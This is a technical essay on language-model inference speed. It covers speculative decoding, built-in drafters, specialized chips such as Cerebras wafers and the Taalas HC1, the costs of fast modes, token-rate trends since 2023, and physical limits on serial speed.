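Teams at Google Research and DeepMind independently devised speculative decoding, described in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023). The method works because a model can check tokens much faster than it can write them. A model can process many tokens together if it already has them, as it does with a prompt. A pass over five tokens takes about as long as a pass over one, because the extra tokens mostly use arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle.

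One round works like this:

1. The draft model writes *g* tokens, one after another, and the software records the probability *q* that the draft model gave each one.
2. The large model runs one forward pass over the text so far and all *g* guesses. This gives its own probability *p* for each guess, as well as its probabilities for the token that would follow the last one.
3. Starting with the first guess, the software accepts each one with probability min(1, *p/q*). A guess that the large model considers at least as likely as the draft model did always passes.
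4. At the first rejection, the software discards that guess and all later ones. It draws a replacement at random, with probabilities proportional to max(0, *p* − *q*).
5. If every guess passes, the software draws one more token from the large model's probabilities for the next position.

Each round therefore produces between 1 and *g* + 1 tokens. In an example from Leviathan and colleagues, a 38-token sentence took nine runs of the large model.

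The random acceptance step makes the output follow the large model's probabilities exactly. Suppose the draft model gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, while the large model gives them 30% and 70%. The draft model guesses "cat" 60% of the time, and the software accepts half of those guesses, so the output is "cat" 30% of the time. The software replaces the other half with "dog", the only word the draft model rated too low. These replacements add 30% to the 40% of cases in which the draft model guessed "dog" itself, so the output is "dog" 70% of the time.

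The same argument works for any number of possible tokens. The draft model proposes token *x* and the software accepts it with probability

*q(x) × min(1, p(x) ÷ q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))*

Adding up min(*p(x)*, *q(x)*) over all tokens gives the acceptance rate, *a*. The software rejects the guess with probability 1 − *a*, and then picks *x* as the replacement with probability (*p(x)* − min(*p(x)*, *q(x)*)) ÷ (1 − *a*). Multiplying these gives the probability of getting *x* as a replacement, *p(x)* − min(*p(x)*, *q(x)*). Adding the probability of getting *x* as an accepted guess, min(*p(x)*, *q(x)*), gives a total of *p(x)*.

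A bad draft model can therefore waste time but can't make the text worse, so speculative decoding avoids the trade-off between speed and quality that Erdil described. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues checked this with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. It solved 47.0% of a set of programming problems with speculative decoding and 45.1% without. Random sampling produces small differences like this one.

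### How much speed it can add

Every pass produces at least one token. It produces a second if the software accepts the first guess, which has probability *a*, and a third if it accepts the first two, which has probability *a*² if each guess has the same independent chance. The expected number of tokens per pass is

*1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) ÷ (1 − a)*

With an acceptance rate of 0.8 and drafts of four tokens, this comes to 3.36. The speed-up is lower because drafting also takes time. If one step of the draft model takes a fraction *c* of the time of a full pass, a round lasts 1 + *g* × *c* passes, and

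*speed-up = (1 − a^(g+1)) ÷ ((1 − a) × (1 + g × c))*

If a draft step takes a tenth as long as a full pass, a round with four guesses takes 1.4 times as long as a normal pass, so the speed-up is 3.36 ÷ 1.4, or 2.4. Six guesses give the largest speed-up, 2.47, and with ten it falls to 2.29. Even if drafts were endless and took no time, each pass would produce at most 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) tokens on average, which is 5 in this example.

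| Acceptance rate | Tokens per pass, four guesses | Speed-up if a draft step takes a tenth of a pass | Limit with free, endless drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.77 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.36 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 2.9 | 10 |

Erdil uses (1 − *a^g*) ÷ (1 − *a*), which gives 2.95 tokens per pass instead of 3.36. His version leaves out step 5, so a round in which every guess passes yields *g* tokens rather than *g* + 1. The difference, 0.41, is the probability that all four guesses pass.

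A smaller, less accurate draft model often gives a larger speed-up. Leviathan and colleagues tested draft models on English-to-German translation, with an 11-billion-parameter model checking their guesses. With an 800-million-parameter draft model, 82% of guesses passed and translation ran 1.7 times as fast. With a 77-million-parameter model, 75% passed, but translation ran 3.4 times as fast because the smaller model drafted much more quickly.

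The draft model that Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues trained for Chinchilla had 4 billion parameters but only eight layers, because each layer adds time when a model is split across many chips. It produced a token in 1.8 milliseconds, while an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model took 5. With the draft model, Chinchilla's time per token on programming problems fell from 14.1 milliseconds to 5.7, which raised its speed from 71 tokens per second to 175. That was faster than the chips' memory bandwidth would have allowed at one token per forward pass.

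The gain can be smaller when the large model is already set up to run as fast as possible. In Erdil's full model, drafting with Llama 3 8B raises the top speed of Llama 3 70B from 152 to 189 tokens per second, a gain of 24%. The drafter has two-fifths as many layers as the large model, so the fixed delays in each layer probably make its steps too slow to save much time.

### Building the drafter into the model

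A separate draft model predicts the next tokens from the text alone. Most newer methods instead give the drafter the large model's internal results, which already contain information about later tokens. Medusa, an early example, adds prediction heads to the large model that guess the tokens two, three or more places ahead. EAGLE adds a small network that uses the large model's internal results to draft one token after another. *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference*, a 2024 survey, reports that on one type of task with Vicuna-33B, the speed-up was 1.79 times for a separate draft model, 2.22 times for Medusa and 2.81 times for EAGLE.

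In multi-token prediction, developers train the model to predict several tokens ahead, which gives it a built-in drafter. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.8 and a preview of Tencent's Hy4 among the models that include one. Some drafters also propose a tree of alternative continuations, and the large model checks them all in the same pass. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged the tree from 16 tokens to 60 in tests of EAGLE-3, a later version of EAGLE, tokens per pass rose from 4.51 to 5.26 and the speed-up rose from 2.48× to 2.67×.

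Looped models can draft for themselves without extra parts. They run the same block of layers several times for each token, which lets them do some reasoning without writing it out. *Wavefront Decoding* (Ha and Kim, 2026) uses two such models, Ouro-2.6B, which runs its block four times per token, and Huginn-3.5B, which runs it 32 times. The result after the first run in Ouro, or the fourth in Huginn, is usually a good guess at the next token, so the software can start on that token while the earlier one finishes its remaining runs. Both tokens need the same parameters at every run, so the chip reads the parameters once for both.

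This made Ouro 2.42 times as fast and Huginn 3.54 times as fast, and over 90% of guesses passed. Letting Huginn's runs share one KV cache made it up to 4.81 times as fast, but its text no longer exactly matched the output of ordinary decoding. Without the shared cache, Huginn still wrote only 19 tokens per second on the workstation card Ha and Kim used, up from 5. For looped models, the method mostly recovers time lost to looping.

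### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models produce many tokens at once without a separate checking step. They begin with a row of blank positions and fill in or refine many of them in each pass. A model that completes 16 positions in four passes averages four tokens per pass, but if it needs 16 passes, it averages only one, the same as a model that writes tokens one by one.

A model that fills in several positions in the same pass can't base its choice for one on its choices for the others. If a sentence could continue with either "New York" or "Los Angeles", a model choosing both words at once might write "New Angeles". Extra passes can fix such clashes, but they take time. *DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026) reports that openly available diffusion models generally write worse text than ordinary models, and that keeping the quality acceptable often takes so many passes that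 much of the speed is lost. The early diffusion model LLaDA performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but fully parallel models of this kind have to set the length of the text in advance and can't use a KV cache efficiently. Block diffusion models reduce both problems by filling in one block of text at a time, in order.

DFlash uses a small block diffusion model as the drafter, so the large model catches its mistakes. The drafter has five layers and proposes a whole block of tokens in a single pass, so longer drafts take hardly any more time. It works well only because it also receives the large model's internal results. A similar drafter without them made generation only two to three times faster. Chen, Liang and Liu found that DFlash made two small Qwen3 models an average of 4.9 times faster when they always chose the most likely token and 4.1 times faster when they sampled at random.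 On mathematics problems, it raised Qwen3-8B's speed from 230 to 1,175 tokens per second on a server with one Nvidia B200 chip.

They also found DFlash 2.4 times as fast as EAGLE-3, but much of that lead seems to come from differences in training and software. Zhou and colleagues retrained both drafters on the same data and ran them in the same program. When Qwen3-8B checked 16 tokens per pass, EAGLE-3 made it 2.5 times as fast and DFlash made it 3.0 times as fast, a lead of about 20%.

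Even after retraining, DFlash was still weak when its drafts were random samples. Its drafter, like other diffusion models, chooses each token in a block without seeing the others. DSpark, a drafter that DeepSeek offers for V4-Pro, adds a quick step that adjusts each token to fit the ones before it. With sampled drafts of the same size, DSpark was about a quarter faster than DFlash on Qwen3-8B.

### A trillion parameters at 1,000 tokens per second

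In June 2026 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi used DFlash to run a model with a trillion parameters at more than 1,000 tokens per second on one server with eight standard graphics processors. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) contrasts these processors with the specialized chips other companies use to reach such speeds. A rate of 1,000 tokens per second is almost 120 times the speed at which Epoch AI assumes people think. Xiaomi offered this version for a two-week trial, at about ten times the speed of its normal service and three times the price.

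Xiaomi combined DFlash with two techniques that shorten each pass. First, it stored the parameters of the model's experts in 4 bits, training the model to tolerate the rounding, and kept the other parameters at their original precision. Second, TileRT, a team that builds software for running models, kept one program running continuously on the chips, much as Cohere did with its single kernel.

The drafter proposes blocks of eight tokens, and Xiaomi measured how many tokens each pass produced on average:

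| Type of work | Tokens per pass | Tokens per second at 159 passes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6.30 | 1,000 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 5.56 | 880 |
| Agent tasks | 4.29 | 680 |

The last column assumes that the figure of 1,000 tokens per second applies to coding. At that speed, the model needs only 159 rounds of drafting and checking per second, or one every 6.3 milliseconds. More than four-fifths of its output tokens come after the first in each pass. Xiaomi says that the acceptance rate for drafted tokens is still low in general conversation, where the next words are harder to predict.

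### Busy servers and long texts

Speculative decoding relies on idle arithmetic units, and a busy server has fewer of them. EAGLE-3 with a tree of 60 tokens made Llama 3.1 8B 1.9 times as fast on school mathematics problems when the server handled one request at a time. With 32 requests at once, the same setup ran at 0.6 times the normal speed. DFlash still ran at 1.6 times the normal speed with 32 requests, down from 2.4 times with one.

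Checking fewer guesses per pass helps when the server is busy. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with 64 requests at once, the newer drafters still made generation 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast when each pass checked eight tokens, but gave almost no speed-up with 16. *DScale* (2026) attributes 83% of the chip's working time to checking and 11% to drafting when DFlash handles 16 requests, so even a drafter that took no time would make the whole process at most 12% faster. An operator who wants one chain of thought to run as fast as possible has to keep the server nearly empty, which adds to the cost of high serial speed.

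Mixture-of-experts models also seem to gain less, even for a single user. On programming problems, DFlash got 8.09 tokens per pass from Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model of this type, but made it only 3.5 times as fast. The dense Qwen3-8B produced fewer tokens per pass (6.50) but became 4.2 times as fast. This is probably because the guessed tokens go to different experts in a mixture-of-experts model, so the chip has to read more parameters to check them.

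A drafter can produce fewer tokens per pass on long texts if it has not seen any in training. Chen, Liang and Liu tested a drafter trained on texts of about 4,000 tokens. On government reports, tokens per pass fell from 4.53 at 1,000 tokens of text to 2.09 at 32,000. A short round of further training on longer texts raised the figure at 32,000 tokens to 3.56. The drop matters for reasoning models, whose chains of thought can reach that length.

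### Hard tokens

A draft model tends to fail where the large model's next-token prediction is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues measured this uncertainty as entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible. DFlash-type drafters averaged 5.72 tokens per pass on the low-entropy half of ten benchmarks and 3.27 on the high-entropy half. Within a text, accepted tokens also tended to have lower entropy than the token at which the draft failed.

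Tasks on the same subject can differ widely in how predictable their text is. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, had the lowest entropy of the ten benchmarks, and SWE-Bench, in which models fix problems in real software projects, had the highest. SWE-Bench is much closer to a researcher's work, so speed-ups on real projects may be smaller than those measured on puzzles.

Other measurements show a weaker link between entropy and acceptance. Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, found correlations between −0.15 and −0.20 across nearly 100,000 guessed tokens. Chat had the highest entropy and the highest acceptance rate, the opposite of what Xiaomi saw. *EntMTP* (2026) reports that entropy was the best predictor of tokens per pass in mathematics and code, but that the success of recent guesses was a better predictor in chat and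 creative writing. Acceptance depends on how well the drafter imitates a particular model. In Ha and Kim's tests, translation had the lowest acceptance rate of any task for Ouro, at 80%, and the highest for Huginn, at 97%.

Written reasoning is fairly predictable. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition for strong high-school students, Qwen3-8B produced 5.74 tokens per pass with its reasoning mode on and 7.08 with it off. When the model sampled at random, it produced 4.69 with reasoning on and 4.73 with it off. On difficult science questions, DFlash made the reasoning model about four times as fast.

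None of these tests involved original research, where a small drafter might mispredict more of the important steps. Each pass ends at the first wrong guess, so the large model needs at least one pass per wrong guess. If the drafter mispredicts 1,000 tokens in a 10,000-token chain of thought, the large model needs at least 1,000 passes, and the speedup is at most tenfold. With 4,000 wrong guesses, the limit is 2.5 times. But a new idea may take only a few hard-to-predict tokens to write down, followed by pages of routine algebra or code that the drafter predicts well.

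## Specialized chips and the speeds reached in practice

Speculative decoding gets more tokens out of each forward pass. Several companies have instead built chips that shorten the pass by avoiding slow memory. Nvidia's processors and most other AI chips keep a model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory, on separate pieces of silicon beside the processor. The alternative is SRAM, the memory used in a chip's caches, which sits next to the arithmetic units. SRAM is much faster to read but takes up far more silicon per bit, so a chip that relies on it can hold less data. Companies using specialized chips have run one of the most capable models at up to 750 tokens per second and a small model at 17,000. The standard service for leading models runs at about 50 tokens per second.

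### A chip the size of a wafer

Chipmakers normally print many chips on a disc of silicon called a wafer and then cut them apart. Cerebras makes the whole wafer into one chip, the WSE-3, with 900,000 processor cores and 44 gigabytes of memory (SRAM) spread among them. Cerebras (2026) puts the chip's memory bandwidth at 21 petabytes per second, about 6,000 times that of Nvidia's H100. At that rate, the WSE-3 can read its entire memory in two microseconds, while an H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its own.

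Large models don't fit on one wafer, so Cerebras gives each wafer a few complete layers and passes the results from one wafer to the next. This pipelining doesn't speed up a single chain of thought on ordinary chips, but a wafer reads its layers almost instantly. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits would fill 23 wafers, and reading all its parameters would take 48 microseconds.

Actual speeds are much lower than this suggests. Cerebras ran Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens per second, according to myainews.pages.dev's *Cerebras Runs Trillion-Parameter AI Model Nearly 7x Faster Than GPU Clouds* (2026). Each token therefore took about a millisecond, and reading the parameters can account for only about 5% of that time. Most of the rest probably goes to moving numbers between cores and between wafers, so synchronization has replaced memory as the main limit.

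*Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes two drawbacks of the design. A current Nvidia chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, six and a half times as much as the wafer, so a wafer has less room for users' KV caches. The wafer's external connections also carry only 150 gigabytes per second, which is enough to pass one token's results to the next wafer but makes it difficult to divide a single layer between wafers.

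The system is also expensive to build and cool. Xie and colleagues estimate that the wafer costs about $20,000 and the parts for a complete system about $450,000, including custom power and cooling equipment and a server that stores KV caches. Each wafer uses 25 kilowatts. At a Cerebras site in Oklahoma, a cooling plant chills water to 5°C, whereas Nvidia's comparable racks can run on water as warm as 45°C. Every wafer also has defects, so Cerebras makes 970,000 cores on each, switches on 900,000, and changes the wiring for each batch to bypass the faulty ones. Holding a trillion parameters on 23 wafers would take over $10 million in parts and 575 kilowatts, although the same parameters would fit in the memory of four Nvidia chips.

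In August 2026, Cerebras (2026) announced the CS-4, a system with three wafers that each receive twice as much power as before. The company says the CS-4 is up to twice as fast as its predecessor, the CS-3, and that a signal can pass between wafers in as little as two microseconds. Cerebras extrapolates from internal tests that the CS-4 can run models with more than 10 trillion parameters at over 1,000 tokens per second. The CS-4 product page gives the model size as 50 trillion parameters.

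The lower figure is plausible. At 8 bits, 10 trillion parameters would fill 227 wafers, and the delays between them would add up to 0.45 milliseconds per token. A speed of 1,000 tokens per second allows one millisecond per token, so more than half of that time would be left for everything else. Fifty trillion parameters would fill 1,136 wafers, and if every token passed through every wafer, the delays would total 2.3 milliseconds at 8 bits and 1.1 milliseconds at 4 bits. To reach 1,000 tokens per second at that size, Cerebras would have to let tokens skip some wafers or produce several tokens per pass.

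### Hundreds of small chips

The chip company Groq also keeps models in SRAM but uses many ordinary-sized chips. Nvidia obtained the design in a $20 billion deal in December 2025 and now sells it as the Groq 3 LPX. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that each chip holds about 500 megabytes. A rack of 256 chips holds 128 gigabytes and reads 40 petabytes per second, or about 156 terabytes per second for each chip.

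Because the model is divided among so many chips, delays between them matter a lot. A signal takes 350 nanoseconds to get from one chip to another, about a third of the time Erdil assumed for neighbouring H100s. Software decides in advance what each part of the chip will do in every clock cycle, and the chips have no caches and do not reorder their work as they run. This should avoid much of the launching and waiting that slowed Chen's H100.

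The main tradeoff is lower memory capacity. Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-parameter model from Google, needs about 62 chips to hold its weights at 8 bits, not counting any KV cache. A trillion-parameter model would need 2,000 chips, or eight racks. Nvidia's presentation did not include results for models of that size.

### A chip built for one model

The start-up Taalas builds a model's parameters into the chip itself. Its demonstration chip, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. In Taalas's own tests, with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each, the chip generated more than 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. That is about 59 microseconds per token, or less than two microseconds for each of the model's 32 layers.

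The HC1 is similar to the machine proposed in the LessWrong debate, which gave every parameter its own multiplier, but it uses less hardware per parameter. It has 53 billion transistors for eight billion parameters, or fewer than seven each, which is far too few to give every parameter a conventional multiplier. Even so, the model nearly fills an 815-square-millimetre chip, and manufacturing equipment limits an ordinary chip to 858 square millimetres. A trillion-parameter model would need about 125 such chips, and sending data between them would add delays that the single-chip demonstration avoids.

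The HC1 is also inflexible, since running a different model requires a different chip. Leading developers replace their models quickly. Anthropic's Opus line, for example, went from version 4.6 in February 2026 to 5.5 by November. A chip like the HC1 therefore makes more sense for a task that an older model already does well enough.

### Speeds of current systems

In August 2026 OpenAI began a limited preview of a faster service for GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the service generates up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed, which is therefore about 54 tokens per second. Cerebras, which provides the hardware, says the fast version is the same model, with the same parameters at the same precision. In February OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller programming model, on Cerebras hardware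 at over 1,000 tokens per second. Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* reports that Cerebras's CS-4 runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at more than 4,400 tokens per second.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Hardware or service | Tokens per second | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Taalas HC1 | over 17,000 | Taalas |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | not public | Cerebras | over 1,000 | OpenAI |
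| By May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | not public | Anthropic, standard | about 40 | OpenRouter, in Xie and colleagues |
| By May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | not public | Anthropic, fast | over 100, later about 70 | OpenRouter, in Xie and colleagues |
| May 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | Cerebras | 981 | Artificial Analysis |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | not public | OpenAI, Standard | about 54 | Calculated from OpenAI's figures |
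| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | not public | OpenAI, Ultrafast, on Cerebras | up to 750 | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | Cerebras CS-4 | over 4,400 | Cerebras |
| August 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware |

Artificial Analysis tested the Groq 3 LPX on a private service that handled one request at a time, with prompts of about 100,000 tokens. The fastest public service in the comparison reached 870 tokens per second while sharing its machines among many customers. Part of the fourfold difference in speed may come from the private service having no other users rather than from the chip. Nvidia also demonstrated 10,996 tokens per second on stage with the same model, but its presenter pointed out that the company had measured this itself.

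The next table compares four of these rates with the human rates given earlier for narration, silent reading and thought. The rate for thought is Epoch AI's assumption.

| System | Times narration | Times silent reading | Times assumed thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard (54) | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast (750) | 210 | 140 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX (3,431) | 960 | 650 | 410 |
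| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas HC1 (17,000) | 4,800 | 3,200 | 2,000 |

The most capable models write about ten to a few hundred times as fast as people speak. Writing a million times as fast as speech would require 3.6 million tokens per second, about 200 times the HC1's rate.

### Why small models set the records

Small models reach the highest speeds, and large models run more slowly even on the same hardware. When Cerebras opened its service in August 2024, it offered Llama 3.1 8B at 1,800 tokens per second and the 70-billion-parameter version at 450 (Willison, 2024). The programmer Simon Willison tried the smaller model and got 1,833. The larger model has 2.5 times as many layers, and at 16 bits per parameter it would need at least four of Cerebras's wafer-sized chips, while the smaller one fits on one.

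The number of layers alone would make a large model much slower, even on a chip like Taalas's HC1. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers. If each took as long as a layer on the HC1, the model would generate about 4,300 tokens per second instead of the HC1's 17,000. Wider layers and connections between chips would lower that further.

Speed records also don't measure how capable a model is. In July 2026 the fastest models listed in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* were Inception Labs' Mercury 2, at 939 tokens per second, and HyperNova 60B, at 436. Neither was among the most capable models, which were led by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. As with Vinge's fast-thinking dog, speed doesn't make up for a lack of ability. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 can write 2,000 times as fast as a person is assumed to think and still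 fail at most of a researcher's work. GPT-5.6 Sol's 750 tokens per second is therefore a much better guide to the speed of automated research than the HC1's 17,000.

### What speed costs

On a given machine, operators increase the speed each user gets mainly by serving fewer users at once. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes one configuration in which raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second reduces output per chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. The tenfold increase in speed therefore requires about 30 times as much chip time per token.

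An industry benchmark from November 2026, MLPerf Endpoints, showed a similar pattern on Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the system generated 160.9 tokens per second for each user when it handled five requests at once and 31.9 when it handled 1,536. With five requests, it was five times as fast for each user but produced about a sixtieth as many tokens in total.

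Customers can buy some of this speed through fast modes. When Anthropic launched one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it promised 2.5 times the speed at six times the price, or $150 per million output tokens instead of $25 (Willison, 2026). A chain of 100,000 tokens would take 42 minutes and cost $2.50 at the standard speed of 40 tokens per second. At 100 tokens per second it would take 17 minutes and cost $15, so the customer would pay an extra $12.50 to save 25 minutes. The fast mode later slowed to about 70 tokens per second, so the same $12.50 saved only 18 minutes.

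Fast modes have since become much cheaper. In late 2026 Anthropic charged $40 per million output tokens for the fast version of Claude Opus 5.5 and $80 for Claude Fable 5.2, again for up to 2.5 times the normal speed. Both prices are twice the standard rate, according to claudefa.st, an independent guide. If Opus 5.5 ran at Opus 4.6's initial speeds, the 25 minutes would now cost $2.

Anthropic's *Fast mode* notes that the faster setting uses the same model with the same abilities, and that it speeds up writing rather than shortening the wait for the first token. It is therefore most useful for long chains of thought, where most of the time goes into writing. Anthropic still recommends the standard mode for long tasks that an agent does on its own, saying that speed matters less there. A company whose research depended on the results of such tasks might choose the faster mode anyway.

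Some customers already value speed highly. In April 2026 SemiAnalysis spent 80% of its AI budget on the fast version of Opus 4.6. Many of its engineers refused to switch to the newer Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode. Xie and colleagues say this was the first time the firm had passed up the most capable model for a faster one. These engineers were waiting for the model's answers as they worked, so their preferences may not apply to agents that run unattended.

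Newer hardware makes fast inference cheaper, and counting arithmetic operations understates the improvement. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how much work each chip can do on typical agent tasks and also takes account of memory and communication between chips. Nexithon Technologies reports that Nvidia's GB300 scores about 25 times as high as the H100, although it does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Chips connected in groups of 72 also score about 1.9 times as high as nearly identical ones in groups of eight. Both results are consistent with memory and synchronization limiting language models more than arithmetic does.

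The index measures capacity, so a score 25 times as high doesn't mean that one chain of thought runs 25 times as fast. Newer chips have a larger advantage at higher speeds. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, a GB300 system produced 20 times as much output as H100s when each user received 40 tokens per second, and 100 times as much at 120. The gap widened because the H100s were so inefficient at the higher speed.

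Li combines the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and finds that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Token rates since 2023

GPT-4 wrote 370 words per minute in April 2023, or about eight tokens per second. By August 2026, OpenAI's standard service for GPT-5.6 Sol was six to seven times as fast, and Ultrafast was about 90 times as fast. Over those 40 months, the standard speed grew by an average factor of about 1.8 a year, and the top speed by a factor of about 3.9. These averages compare only two models from one company, and the increase was far from steady.

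Most of the rise in standard speeds had happened by 2024, when Erdil treated 50 tokens per second as typical. In 2026, the standard services for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at about 40 and 54 tokens per second. These speeds fit Pope's rule of about 20 milliseconds per pass.

Top speeds rose sharply in 2024, but at first only for smaller models. Fortune (2024) reports that Groq reached 500 tokens per second in February and 800 in April, SambaNova, another chip company, passed 1,000 in May, and Cerebras reached 1,800 in August and 2,000 a month later. Cerebras then ran Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of the time, at 969 tokens per second. On the same model, TechRadar reports 164 tokens per second for SambaNova, 20 for Microsoft's cloud service and 13 for Amazon's.

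Cerebras' speed on very large open models has hardly changed since then, with Kimi K2.6 reaching 981 tokens per second in May 2026. The two models differ too much in design for this to prove that the hardware hasn't improved. Xiaomi reached a similar speed in June with eight standard graphics processors. The bigger change in 2026 was that a leading company's best model became available at such speeds. OpenAI expects Ultrafast to change how its researchers work. They often start experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and the company hopes they will fit several rounds into one working day.

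## What physics allows

Because signals can't travel faster than light, a machine the size of a server rack could run a large model at about 200,000 tokens per second at most. That is roughly 24,000 times the speed at which Epoch AI assumes people think. To be a million times faster than people, the machine would have to be a few centimetres wide, and with present chips it would produce far more heat than anyone knows how to remove. The speed limits from thermodynamics and quantum mechanics are much higher, and none rules out a million-fold advantage.

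### Why clock rates stopped rising

Until the early 2000s, chipmakers made serial computation faster largely by raising clock rates. Smaller transistors switched faster and ran on a lower voltage, so each generation of chips could hold more of them without producing more heat per square centimetre. This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, broke down around 2004. The power that a switching circuit uses follows

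*power ∝ clock frequency × voltage²*

and voltage had almost stopped falling. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, traces this to the insulating layer that controls each transistor. That layer was already only several atoms thick, and current leaks through thin insulation. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling. The industry had once expected 10 gigahertz from chips with 45-nanometre features, but in practice they ran at 3 to 4.

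Chipmakers began putting several slower processor cores on each chip. Suppose lowering a core's clock rate by 20% allows its voltage to fall by 20% too. Its power then drops to 0.8³, or 51%, of what it was, so two such cores use about as much power as one fast core and do 1.6 times as much work. But each core runs a single chain of steps at only 80% of the old speed.

Wires also limit a chip's speed. At 5 gigahertz a clock cycle lasts 200 picoseconds, in which light travels six centimetres. Signals in a chip's thin wires are much slower and can't cross the chip in one cycle. Shrinking a chip makes its transistors faster but its wires slower relative to them, and by 2014 wires caused most of the delay in a circuit. Designers add gates called repeaters to boost signals on long wires. Markov reports that repeaters made up 50 to 80% of all gates in high-performance chips.

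As a result, growth in single-thread performance, the speed of a program that runs as one sequence of instructions, slowed sharply. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* cites figures from the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson that put this growth at 52% a year in the 1980s and 3% a year by 2018. Speed doubles every 20 months at the first rate and every 23 years at the second.

Token rates kept rising anyway, because a typical chip goes through millions of clock cycles per token and spends many of them waiting for data. Engineers can still remove much of that waiting, even if clocks never get faster.

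### How far light can travel per token

Llama 3 405B needs 378 synchronizations between chips for each token. Light takes 13 nanoseconds to cross a two-metre rack and return, so 378 round trips take five microseconds, even if the chips do everything else instantly. In general,

*highest token rate = c ÷ (2 × L × N)*

where *c* is the speed of light, *L* the width of the machine and *N* the number of synchronizations per token. The table shows this limit for Llama 3 405B and for a model with 61 layers, the number in DeepSeek-V3, assuming three synchronizations per layer in both.

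| Width of machine | 126 layers, tokens per second | 61 layers, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 200,000 | 410,000 |
| 20 centimetres | 2 million | 4.1 million |
| 5 centimetres | 7.9 million | 16 million |

These figures are approximate. Signals in ordinary glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would lower the limit for the largest machine to about 130,000. But adding up the results at the centre of the rack instead of at one end would halve the distance and double the limit, and producing four tokens per pass would quadruple it.

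Existing machines are far from this limit. Davies and colleagues allow 1.5 microseconds for each synchronization in a large group of chips, which is long enough for light to cross the rack and return more than 100 times. Taalas's single-chip HC1 takes about 59 microseconds per token. Light would need only 18 nanoseconds, about 1/3,000 of that time, to make three round trips across the chip for each of the model's 32 layers. Most of the delay in current systems therefore comes from electronics, which engineers can improve.

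### Why heat resists shrinking

Packing the same chips into a machine half as wide doubles the limit that the speed of light sets on how fast it can run, but leaves only a quarter of the outer surface to release heat. If the machine then runs twice as fast, it does twice as much work per second, so each square centimetre of surface has to release eight times as much heat.

A million times the assumed speed of human thought is 8.4 million tokens per second. Llama 3 405B needs about 810 billion operations per token, so running it at that speed would take about 6.8 × 10^18 operations per second. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second and draws 700 watts, according to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. A machine with the same efficiency would draw 4.8 megawatts. The light limit would require it to be at most 4.7 centimetres wide, so a cube-shaped machine would have to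 give off 36 kilowatts per square centimetre, about 500 times as much as an H100 and nearly six times as much as the surface of the Sun.

Engineers could pump coolant through the inside of the cube, but the channels would push the chips further apart. A better option is a model that needs fewer operations per token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs only about 98 billion and has half as many layers as Llama 3 405B. By the same calculation, it would draw about 580 kilowatts in a machine ten centimetres wide, or one kilowatt per square centimetre, which is still 15 times the heat output of an H100 for the same area. Even the 8-billion-parameter model on Taalas's HC1 would draw about 95 kilowatts at this speed, on a chip of about eight square centimetres.

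All of these estimates are probably too low. An H100 is most efficient when many requests share each read of the parameters, and a machine built to run one chain of thought would lose that advantage.

### The minimum energy of a computation

Present chips use far more energy than physics requires. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

*E = k × T × ln 2*

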